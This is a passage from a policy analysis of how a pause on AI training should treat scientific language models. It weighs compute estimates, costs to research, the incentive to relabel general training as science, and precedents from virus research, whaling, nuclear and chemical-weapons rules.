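There is good evidence that models trained only on domain data, such as Evo 2, are narrow, even though nobody can give them a general test. They are not built on a general-purpose model, their training data contains no ordinary language, and they cannot output words. Each fact is weak evidence alone, but together they leave few ways for a model to gain general ability, and officials can check all three before training. Burden and colleagues would exclude any model that cannot take instructions for varied tasks. However, they count worked examples as instructions, so a model that could learn many unrelated tasks from examples would still need testing.

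General models sold for science are also easy to classify. For example, benchmark results for the ordinary Claude models are enough to show that Claude for Life Sciences is general.

Whether a domain model that accepts text prompts can be shown to be narrow depends on what it outputs and what model it is built on. There is a strong case that ProteinDT is narrow, because it can output only proteins and its language component is small. This case is based on the model's design rather than test results, and it would weaken if a developer replaced the language component with a much more powerful one. ChatNT answers in English and is built on a general-purpose model, so testers could measure its general abilities in the same way as TxGemma's. Until they do, its focus on biological sequences is not good evidence that it is narrow.

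Current tests can show that a model adapted from a general language model is general, but they cannot establish that it is narrow. Intern-S1 and the conversation version of TxGemma are clearly general. Ether0 and the prediction version of TxGemma lost general abilities, but that version of TxGemma still does far better than chance across 57 subjects, and nobody has published comparable results for ether0. Testers can say with more confidence whether the new training raised a model's general scores above its base model's. In the published results, the new training lowered general scores in both versions of TxGemma and raised them modestly in Intern-S1.

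## What each default would cost science

If no test can show that an adapted language model is narrow, restricting such models by default would stop developers from training large ones, however useful they might be. The loss to science would depend on how many models a pause covered and how well scientists could manage without them.

### How many models are large enough to be affected

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives the broadest count. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Epoch AI estimates training computation for only a small subset, ranging from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, but most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters would have to process about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach 10²² FLOP, the level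 at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. Most biology models are therefore probably too small for the pause to affect.

Published figures for individual models suggest the same. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) reconstructs the computation used for three brain-scan models, and *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives figures for three protein models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts xTrimoPGLM-100B, a much larger protein model, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. ProteinDT would have used less than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP even if it had a billion parameters and was trained on its 441,000 pairs 100 times, at 1,000 tokens a pair.

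| Training computation | Domain-only models | Hybrid models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | BrainLM-13M (8 × 10¹⁷), BrainMASS (3 × 10¹⁸), BrainLM-111M (2 × 10²⁰), ESM2-150M (about 10²¹), AMPLIFY-120M (1.6 × 10²¹), ProtBERT (6 × 10²¹) | ProteinDT (below 3 × 10²⁰) |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | xTrimoPGLM-100B (6 × 10²³) | TxGemma, largest version (1.1 × 10²²), ether0 (at most about 1.3 × 10²³), Intern-S1 (8.4 × 10²³) |
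| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | ESM3 (1.1 × 10²⁴), Evo 2 (2 × 10²⁴) | |

Seven of these 13 models are below 10²² FLOP, four are in the middle band and two are above it. The true share of small models is probably higher, because large ones attract more attention and more published estimates. The figures also cover biology much better than materials science or climate research.

A default for hybrid models would affect only three models in the table: TxGemma, ether0 and Intern-S1. The two biggest models in the table, Evo 2 and ESM3, would need their own exception under either default.

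More models will cross the thresholds as the field grows. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for the largest protein and DNA language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year, although the plausible range is wide, from 2 to 6. At 3.7-fold, the largest runs grow tenfold in

log 10 / log 3.7 ≈ 1.8 years.

For specialised models such as AlphaFold, the rate is about 2.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes nearly three years. A pause that affected few scientific models in its first year could affect many more by its fifth.

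Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit biology models more than computation does. If that is right, a cap on training would slow biology models less than chatbots, and laboratories could keep collecting the data that later models would need.

### What language adds

The broadest comparison tested TxGemma on 66 drug-development tasks against the best specialist model for each. TxGemma did as well or better on 50 tasks, including 26 where it was clearly better, and the specialist did better on the other 16. A drug company could reasonably prefer one such model to dozens of separate ones. But if the company had to use the specialists, it would not lose much accuracy on most tasks.

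*Foundation Models for AI-Enabled Biological Design* (2025) describes a case study in which researchers asked Nach0, a model of chemistry and language, for a drug-like molecule that would inhibit the enzyme Janus kinase 3. They made the request in English. Nach0 had a discovery rate of 0.11 per cent, while a model that used three-dimensional structures had a rate of 1.53 per cent, about 14 times higher. Nach0 had no information about those structures, so the gap may have little to do with language.

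The evidence from single-cell biology, which measures gene activity one cell at a time, is mixed. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) cites a study in which language models with up to 13 billion parameters performed worse than scGPT, a model trained only on single-cell data, at tasks such as identifying cell types. It finds the Cell2Sentence models, another group of adapted language models, "much more competitive" with scGPT but expensive to train. Their developers, at Yale and Google, claim in the abstract in vandijklab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card* that their approach outperforms both specialised single-cell models and general language models.

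Language can also make a model slow to use. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) includes a Cell2Sentence model with only 410 million parameters. A full run on a single graphics processor was estimated to take several weeks, which was too long for the benchmark.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of language. That would require training two models on the same molecules with the same computation, and giving text to only one of them. The comparisons also leave out the convenience of working in plain language, which could matter more than a few points of accuracy, though its value is still conjecture.

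*Intern-S1-Pro* reports that its model covers more than 100 specialised tasks and beats proprietary models on scientific ones. This comparison with other language models shows the benefit of scientific training. How much science would lose from a restriction depends on how much language improves a scientific model, which the comparison doesn't measure.

### A drug combination tested in cells

C2S-Scale, the largest Cell2Sentence model, is one of the best examples of a hybrid model helping to make a discovery. Google and Yale built it by fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on more than 57 million human and mouse cells. They turned each cell into a "cell sentence", a list of gene names that starts with the most active gene, so the model could learn from cells the same way it had learned from English.

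*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes how the Google and Yale researchers used the model to look for a cancer treatment. The immune system overlooks many tumours because their cells display too few of the molecular signals it uses to recognise them. Interferon, a protein that immune cells use to communicate, can increase this display, called antigen presentation, but there is often too little interferon near a tumour to have much effect. The researchers wanted a drug that would strengthen a weak interferon signal without affecting cells that had no such signal.

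They simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, both in patient samples that contained immune cells and a little interferon and in isolated cells with no immune activity. The model predicted that silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2, would greatly increase antigen presentation in the patient samples and do almost nothing in the isolated cells. Azizi and Perozzi say that earlier literature had not reported this effect. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the drugs the model picked out were already known to be relevant, which is some evidence that it was not choosing at random.

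The researchers then treated human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the training data:

- Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation.
- A low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect.
- The two together increased antigen presentation by roughly 50 per cent.

The laboratory result matches the prediction, and repeated tests confirmed it. But all the tests were on cells in a dish, so they do not show that immune cells would attack a tumour, or that the combination would be safe or effective in a patient. Azizi and Perozzi call the result an early first step that needs preclinical and clinical validation. They work for Google, and they describe one successful prediction without saying how many others failed in the laboratory.

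It is also unclear how much language contributed to the discovery. Azizi and Perozzi report that smaller models could not work out that the drug's effect depended on the setting, which is evidence that size mattered. But they don't report giving scGPT or another domain-only model the same task.

The MIRI draft would probably not have banned this training run. A single pass through a billion tokens, the minimum size given for the training corpus, would take only about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The real figure may be much higher, since a cell sentence can list 1,000 genes. If each of the 57 million cells took 4,000 tokens, one pass would come to

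6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (57 × 10⁶ × 4,000) ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

That is still below the cap on further training of older models, though the training would need approval. Inspectors who presumed that hybrid models were restricted could have refused it, because Gemma 2 is a general model and the retrained version can still write ordinary text. If they had presumed such models exempt, they would have needed evidence that training on cell sentences was making Gemma more capable in general before they could refuse.

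### What scientists could still use

Much research needs only existing models and small training runs that Scher and colleagues would still allow. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026), for example, studies how single-cell models improve with size, and its experiments ran on consumer graphics cards.

Scientists could also keep adapting domain-only models. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 database started from an existing model. The most common starting point was the ESM-2 family of protein models, used for 58 of them, and another 15 started from ProtBERT. Neither ESM-2 nor ProtBERT uses human language, so a presumption about hybrids would not affect these adaptations.

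A laboratory that could not train a hybrid model could combine an ordinary language model with an existing biology model such as ESM-2. The language model would read the chemist's request, send the protein sequence to ESM-2 and explain the result. Epoch AI's database already includes research agents that use biology models as tools in this way. If hybrid models were restricted, science would lose only what training one model on both kinds of data adds to such a combination. That might be small for predicting toxicity and larger for a task like the silmitasertib screen, but nobody seems to have measured it.

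Existing models would gradually go out of date, and nobody could replace the larger ones. Google trained the base model for C2S-Scale on 13 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, double the main cap. Developers could still teach it new science. They could train a model of that size on about 62 billion tokens without approval, nearly as many as Google used for TxGemma, and on about 617 billion before reaching the cap on further training.

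Some burdens on science would be the same under either default. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. A university with a larger cluster would have to accept monitoring or move its chips, even if it used them only to simulate molecules.

### What happened when the United States paused virus research

Delaying a model harms science less than never building it, provided the delay ends. The American pause on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more contagious or deadly to study how a pandemic might start, gives some idea of how long such delays can last.

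Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes two pauses that lasted much longer than planned. In January 2012, a group of virologists agreed to stop some work on bird flu for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, the White House stopped federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The goal was to have a new policy in less than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced the end of the pause on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began.

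The funding pause worked much like restriction by default. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. Epstein points out that necessary work didn't qualify if it could wait for the new policy. Even so, Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that officials eventually funded 10 of the 21 projects the pause had stopped.

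A strict default with an exemption procedure can let through a substantial share of projects. But that share is a poor guide to how many hybrid models would get permission, because the virologists had to show that their work was urgent, which is much easier to judge than whether a model is narrow.

Researchers disagreed about how much the pause had hurt their work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had been studying mutations that may help bird flu infect mammals. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that his team continued this work without live virus but had to wait to test how the mutations affected replication. The same article describes laboratories in limbo and scientists who spent much time justifying their work.

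Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had helped start the controversy, had to put approved projects on hold for several years and then hoped to resubmit them. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, feared the moratorium "may have delayed vital research", according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. If he is right, science lost very little from the delay. All three were giving opinions and had a stake in the argument, and none measured how many papers or treatments the pause delayed.

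A pause can also affect research outside its target. Scientific American reported in 2014 that the wording of a pause on virus research confused some scientists, because viruses are always mutating and it was hard to say which experiments might "reasonably" make one more dangerous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that scientists use the same procedures to weaken viruses as to strengthen them, often in the same study, so rules on one would affect both. Similarly, if chemistry training also improves a model's general reasoning, it would be hard to restrict one without affecting the other.

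Better data exist on another American policy, the China Initiative. In 2018, it complicated the procedures for research collaborations between the United States and China and reduced their funding. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. They estimate that the policy reduced the first group's yearly citations by 6 per cent. This figure combines the effects of more complicated procedures, lost funding and lost colleagues, whereas a laboratory waiting to train a model would suffer mainly from the procedures.

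### When a delay becomes permanent

Better algorithms could shorten the delay for hybrid models. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a repeat of Intern-S1's scientific training would fit under the cap on further training after about

log 8.4 / log 3 ≈ 1.9 years

and would need no approval after about four. The estimate comes from general AI, so scientific training may improve more slowly. The draft's limits on algorithm research would also slow progress, and the coalition could lower the thresholds as methods improved. The more successfully the pause held back general AI, the longer scientists would have to wait.

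A two-year delay would be annoying for most laboratories, but one lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think possible, would outlast many careers. Students would choose other subjects, and the people who knew how to build these models would retire. These losses are plausible, but the virus pause was too short and affected too few projects to provide evidence of them.

Restrictions can also return after they end. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a US policy of July 2026 that bans federal funding for gain-of-function research it classes as dangerous. Research that might fall into that class may still get funding after extra review. Institutions must check all their proposed and continuing life-science research against the policy's criteria, including work that nobody thinks is risky. Infection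 Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

### What exemption could cost scientists

Exempting scientific models by default would let laboratories start sooner, but inspectors would then have to look for general models among training runs already under way. Investigations can harm research even when the scientists have done nothing wrong. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated American scientists' links with China, scientists in the United States who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less, and the quality of their work fell. This happened whether or not the NIH funded them.

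The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of auditing a training run. The NIH investigations made scientists afraid for their jobs and discouraged them from working with people in another country, and the effects were worse for Asian researchers. An inspector who asked to test a checkpoint would be much less threatening, unless the laboratory faced criminal penalties or an accusation of building superintelligence.

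Inspectors might also stop a run after the laboratory had paid for much of it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten of twelve laboratories go ahead, seven of them with models whose status is unclear. If each run costs $700,000 and inspectors stop two of them halfway because the models are becoming general, the wasted computation costs

2 × 0.5 × $700,000 = $700,000

or $70,000 for each of the ten laboratories. In return, five laboratories finish models that a presumption of restriction would have stopped them from starting. That looks like a good bargain for science as a whole, though not for the two that lost their runs. An insurance fund could share the loss. All of these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has run such a system.

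Stopping a run late would waste more than stopping it early, and late stops may be common if other models, like ether0, look narrower in their early stages than when they are finished. The loss could be even larger if officials withdrew a model after its release. For example, 58 other models depend on the ESM-2 family, and their developers would all have to find a new base if it were withdrawn.

Scientists should probably worry most that one abuse could end the exemption for everyone. Gain-of-function research is a partial precedent. In 2014, federal laboratories reported that they had mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and accidentally contaminated a mild flu strain with a deadly one. None of these incidents involved making a virus more dangerous. But as Epstein explains, the White House responded to them by announcing a pause in funding for gain-of-function research,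 and virologists who had nothing to do with the accidents lost their funding.

If accidents in unrelated work can stop a whole field, an exempt laboratory that secretly trained a powerful general model could easily stop its field too. The field would then have little to reassure the public with. Only 3.2 per cent of the biology models in Epoch AI's database have any documented safeguards, and 2.5 per cent have a documented risk assessment. These figures concern misuse of biology, and most of the models are too small to matter to a pause. Still, laboratories that wanted to keep an exemption would have good reason to document their training runs before being required to.

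## How each default rewards relabelling general training as science

Whether a developer is tempted to pass off a general model as a scientific one depends on what it could gain, how likely inspectors are to find out, and what happens if they do. If the gain were large enough, a laboratory might cheat even at the risk of losing the exemption for its whole field.

### When relabelling pays

Let V be the developer's gain from relabelling, F the penalty if inspectors catch it, and q the chance that they do. A developer who cares only about money gains V with probability 1 − q and loses F with probability q, so relabelling pays when

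(1 − q)V > qF.

To deter it, the penalty must be more than (1 − q)/q times the gain.

In an invented example, hybrid models are presumed exempt, inspectors audit a tenth of the exempt projects, and an audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting relabelling. The detection probability q is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the penalty must exceed 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 times the gain. If inspectors audited every exempt project with the same chance of detection, q would be 0.8 and the penalty would only have to exceed a quarter of the gain.

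| Share of projects examined | Chance of detection (q) | Penalty must exceed | For a gain of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 11.5 × the gain | $1.15 billion |
| 25% | 0.20 | 4 × the gain | $400 million |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.5 × the gain | $150 million |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.25 × the gain | $25 million |

Most start-ups could not pay $1.15 billion, so a regulator that audited only a tenth of projects could not deter them with fines alone.

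Most of the difference in the table comes from how many projects inspectors examine, so the top row does not necessarily represent exemption, or the bottom row restriction. Under restriction, developers need permission and have to submit every project for review. But a government could also presume hybrid models exempt and still inspect all of them, much as nuclear inspectors check peaceful material.

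The default itself has a smaller effect, because it decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose inspectors examine every project and, when a model has been relabelled, find clear proof 50 per cent of the time, inconclusive evidence 30 per cent of the time and nothing suspicious 20 per cent of the time. If hybrid models are presumed exempt, the developer also succeeds in the inconclusive cases, so the penalty must exceed the whole gain to deter relabelling. If they are presumed restricted, officials refuse permission in those cases, and a penalty above 0.4 times the gain is enough. However, officials then also refuse honest developers whose evidence is inconclusive.

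A strict default can also reward relabelling if officials only turn down applications they don't believe, because a dishonest developer then risks only the cost of applying. A one-in-five chance of gaining $100 million is worth $20 million on average, enough to justify a very elaborate application. If the developer could reapply with the same independent chance each time, it would have about a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Even under a strict default, penalties are therefore still needed for people who knowingly mislead officials.

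### What a strict default encourages instead

If using language makes a model suspect, even an honest team may leave it out and build, for example, a protein model that chemists control with numerical settings instead of sentences. Pause advocates might welcome the narrower model, but scientists would lose whatever the language would have added.

Thresholds instead tempt developers to divide a project into several smaller training runs, none of which needs approval. Officials should expect many runs to finish just below any limit they set. Some of this splitting would be harmless, since several small models are usually less capable than one large one, but it would waste computation and let inspectors see only parts of a project. Aguirre's rule that a base model's training counts towards the total would reduce the benefit of splitting.

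Laboratories could also move abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scientists who left because they could not get permission for a protein model would take skills that are also useful for general AI. A lenient default gives them less reason to leave, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest developer to stay and relabel general training as science.

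### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that developers know whether they are relabelling. Many would not, because a team that trains a chemistry model from a general base model can't be sure beforehand how general the result will be. If officials punish the developers of every model that turns out to be general, they will punish some for honest mistakes.

Large penalties make this worse for small laboratories. Suppose a university's model is worth $1 million to it, and the penalty is the $1.15 billion needed to deter a company that stands to gain a hundred times as much. The university would do better not to train the model if its chance of a wrongful penalty were above 0.09 per cent. If a tenth of projects were audited, about one mistaken finding in every 115 audits of honest laboratories would produce that chance. It would be fairer to scale the penalty to the developer's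 likely gain, and to reserve it for developers who hid data or lied about their plans.

The formula also leaves out factors that make relabelling less attractive. Employees may report it, and a company may care about its reputation. But a fine doesn't make it possible to recall a general model after its developer has published the parameters, so a penalty that is large enough on average may still be too weak for the few cases that matter most.

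The calculation also assumes that the regulator wants to catch offenders. A government that benefits from the relabelled activity may prefer to approve it, as critics accused Japan of doing with whaling.

### Scientific whaling

Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling allows any member government to give its own nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits the government "thinks fit". Whaling under the permit is exempt from the rest of the treaty. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so permit holders can sell the meat.

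This clause was much older than the ban it later undermined. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governs the treaty, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. The moratorium took effect in 1986 and made permits far more valuable. Iceland was one of the first countries to use them to continue whaling. It killed an average of 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

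Japan's programme was much larger. Its objection to the moratorium would have left it free to continue whaling, but it withdrew the objection in 1986 and began a research programme called JARPA the following season. The figures here come from the International Court of Justice's summary of the case that eventually followed, *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014). Japan originally proposed to take 825 Antarctic minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke target to 300, then raised that target to about 400 in 1995. Over 18 years its whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales.

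In 2005 Japan replaced JARPA with JARPA II, an open-ended programme to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. The IWC's Scientific Committee had reviewed the plan, but it could only comment on permits, not refuse them. It had not yet finished its final review of JARPA.

### How the Court judged Japan's purpose

Australia sued Japan in 2010. For most of the case, Japan argued that judges could overturn its decision to grant whaling permits only if it was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable, according to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Judgment)*. The judges agreed that whether whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", and they expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits.

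The judges divided the exemption into two questions. They first asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research at all, and found that it broadly did. They declined to define science. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and clear objectives, but the judges thought these described good research rather than what the treaty means by science.

The second question was whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. To answer it, the judges compared the programme's design and conduct with its own stated aims. The International Court of Justice found several mismatches:

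- The minke target was about double that of JARPA's last years, although the two programmes had similar aims.
- Japan had not studied whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of non-lethal methods.
- Whalers took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. They took 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, yet Japan never changed its targets.
- The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them related to its objectives.

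In March 2014 the judges ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them.

The judges reached this result without deciding what Japanese officials wanted. Officials could have motives besides research, and selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed, and Japan could not kill extra whales to fund the research. The judges saw some evidence that funding had influenced the programme's design.

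Judge Yusuf, one of the four dissenters, thought this reasoning was incoherent. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, he objected that the majority had called the activities scientific research while denying that they were for purposes of research. He also thought evaluating a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job. The majority's distinction seems defensible, though, because a programme can contain real research and still kill more whales than the research needs.

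The same distinction suits hybrid models. A company might do excellent chemistry with a model and still give it far more general training than the chemistry requires. Officials could ask the company why the project needed so much computation, or so much data on other subjects, and refuse the exemption if the explanation didn't account for it. They would not need to prove that the company was lying about its interest in chemistry.

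### What happened after the ruling

The International Whaling Commission took up the Court's test in *Resolution 2014-5* (2014), which describes the judgment as highly authoritative guidance on Article VIII. But the Court's order covered only JARPA II. The judges saw no need to forbid unscientific permits in general, since the treaty already did. Figures from the Institute of Cetacean Research, the foundation that ran the Japanese programmes, show that Japan skipped one season and then began a third Antarctic programme, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. That was about 60 per cent below the old target but more than three times the catch in 2012–13.

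Japan has since left the IWC, and it resumed commercial whaling in 2019. Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019) reports that nearly 18,000 whales had been killed under special permits since 1986, the vast majority by Japan, and calls the exemption a loophole. In *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest*, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country spent more than 30 years trying to get commercial whaling reopened by using scientific data to show that it could be sustainable. That could describe either a pretext or research with an openly commercial goal, which is one reason to prefer a test that doesn't depend on motive.

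The main weakness of the whaling exemption was that the government that wanted the whales also issued the permits. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem because neither the United States nor China could approve its own AI training runs alone. This safeguard would be less reliable if both countries wanted exemptions for their own companies, because each might approve the other's doubtful projects in exchange for approval of its own.

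The other weakness was delay. Australia waited almost four years for a judgment, and by then Japan had been issuing permits for 27 years. A training run may take only a few months, so a similar test for AI would have to apply before or during the run.

### India's peaceful explosion

India's nuclear test of 1974 shows what can happen when an exemption depends on a promise about purpose. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but international inspectors did not monitor the reactor. On 18 May 1974, India set off a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

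The description was less absurd then than it sounds now, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed, also treated peaceful nuclear explosions as a real prospect. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would consider any nuclear explosion a breach of their agreement, but India never accepted that interpretation.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports more tightly. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, admitted publicly that the device was a bomb.

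India could defend the label for so long because the same device could serve either purpose. Similarly, a developer may sincerely intend to use a scientific model with strong general abilities only for chemistry, but the model can do the same things as one labelled general.

### Matching purposes to types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has a stricter purpose test. It had to permit ordinary chemistry because factories and hospitals use many toxic substances. Under Article II, toxic chemicals count as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A government that keeps a few grams of sarin to test gas masks may therefore be within the rules, but it could not plausibly justify 50 tonnes the same way.

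The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous substances, including sarin and mustard gas, for permitted purposes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of them a year for medical or other research doesn't have to declare it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can visit the declared sites and compare what they find with what the government reported.

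The test is weaker where the permitted purpose is vague. Law enforcement is also a permitted purpose, and governments argued for years about whether it covered powerful sedatives. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of such drugs into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. The Convention's members did not decide until 2021, by a vote, that law enforcement did not justify using these chemicals as aerosols.

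For a hybrid model, the "types" would be the kinds of data in the training set and the kinds of output the model can produce, and the "quantities" would be the amounts of data and computation. Officials could ask for all of this information before the training run. If a developer wanted to train a protein model with far more computation than would be useful for the available protein data, officials would have good reason to ask what the extra computation was for.

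TxGemma is a harder case. Its two versions used the same computation, so officials would have had only the types of data to go on. Google could reasonably have explained why the conversation version's data included general instructions, but officials would still have had to decide whether a smaller share of them would have been enough.

They would also have less information than chemical inspectors. A toxicologist can estimate how much nerve agent it takes to test a gas mask, but nobody can say with the same confidence how large a model a chemist needs. C2S-Scale's developers found that smaller models could not make the kind of prediction that led them to silmitasertib, so a large training run is not suspicious in itself. The test could still catch gross mismatches, which are probably the ones that matter most.

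### The science products of general AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies a pause would most affect, released products under scientific names. These products show how little people can learn about training from a name.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it also describes as a "frontier reasoning model" (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). The announcement doesn't name a base model, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-Rosalind for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering (*OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*). GPT-Rosalind outperformed OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a test of laboratory research skills.

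The link to the general models is clearer in a later update. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), the new version combines the coding and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5 with stronger knowledge of drug discovery. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was modest on OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 27.5% | 25.1% |
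| Genomics and quantitative biology (GeneBench) | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (LabWorkBench) | 63.2% | 55.8% |

These results suggest that GPT-Rosalind is a general model with some extra scientific skill, so officials should treat it as general unless OpenAI shows otherwise. OpenAI compared the two models only on science, so the results don't show how much the scientific training changed GPT-Rosalind's general abilities.

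Anthropic launched Claude Science in June without a new model. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) reports that it runs Claude models already on sale, including Opus 4.8, and Quartz (2026) attributes the same point to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app in which a "generalist coordinating agent" can use more than 60 scientific skills and database connections. It can also send work to specialised models such as Evo 2 and OpenFold3. A pause on training would not affect this kind of product under either default, because the company only connected existing models to new tools.

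Neither product is evidence that its maker is trying to evade a rule. No binding pause existed, and both companies were open about their products' general abilities. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to use a scientific name. OpenAI calls Rosalind its "life sciences brand" on its product page, *Rosalind*, and drug companies are valuable customers. OpenAI offers the model only to organisations it has vetted, partly to prevent biological misuse. An honest company and one disguising a general model might choose the same name and marketing, so officials can learn almost nothing from them.

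The update to GPT-Rosalind shows how an exemption could go wrong without deception. OpenAI says it plans to keep training more capable models in the series. If a pause exempted scientific models but not general ones, a company would have a strong reason to put its best work on coding and planning into its scientific models, whose customers also want those abilities. General capability could then keep growing in a product that really was for scientists.

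### Making an exemption hard to abuse

A pause could reduce relabelling by making it less profitable. The rules could let a company train an exempt model but forbid it to sell the model as a general assistant or use it as the base for one. If this cut the gain by 90 per cent, the penalty needed to deter relabelling when inspectors audit a tenth of projects would fall from 11.5 times the original gain to 1.15 times. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-Rosalind suggest that companies can sell a scientific model to a limited group of customers. But the condition would be hard to enforce if the company used the model privately to improve its other AI systems, and it would fail completely if the developer published the parameters. Universities often publish theirs so that others can check and build on the work, so the condition would also hinder honest scientists.

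Permission could also depend on a plan. The judges in the whaling case criticised JARPA II's open-ended schedule and thought intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. A laboratory could declare its data, computation and scientific goals for a single run, and agree to explain any large departure. Inspectors could then notice that a run had used twice the planned computation or an undeclared collection of computer code, without judging how general the model had become.

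If scientific training is exempt, the pause should cover every other kind of training. The International Court of Justice read the whaling rules as covering all whaling except research and aboriginal subsistence hunting, so Japan could not claim some third category if its whaling failed to qualify as research. A cap on computation works the same way, because it applies to a training run whatever the developer calls it. A pause that banned only "general-purpose" training would be easier to escape, since a developer whose model failed to qualify as scientific could still argue that it was industrial or educational.

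Exemptions are hardest to abuse when they depend on features that a developer cannot easily fake. Training a model that outputs only protein sequences and has no general base model would be a poor way to develop general AI, whatever the developer intended. A rule exempting such models could be simple and quick to apply. It would not cover Intern-S1 or TxGemma, whose developers would need more detailed evidence about what the training was for and what it had changed.

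## Who must prove what, and how strongly

Whichever default a pause adopted, officials would still have to judge models like Intern-S1 and TxGemma on the evidence. The result would depend on several choices besides the default:

- who brings the evidence
- how strong it must be
- when it is due
- who pays for it
- what happens if officials don't reply
- who hears appeals

Two governments could both presume that hybrid models are restricted and still treat the same laboratory very differently. One might accept a signed description of the training data, pay for the review, and let the laboratory proceed if the review missed its deadline. The other might demand test results, charge the laboratory for checking them, and set no deadline for its decision.

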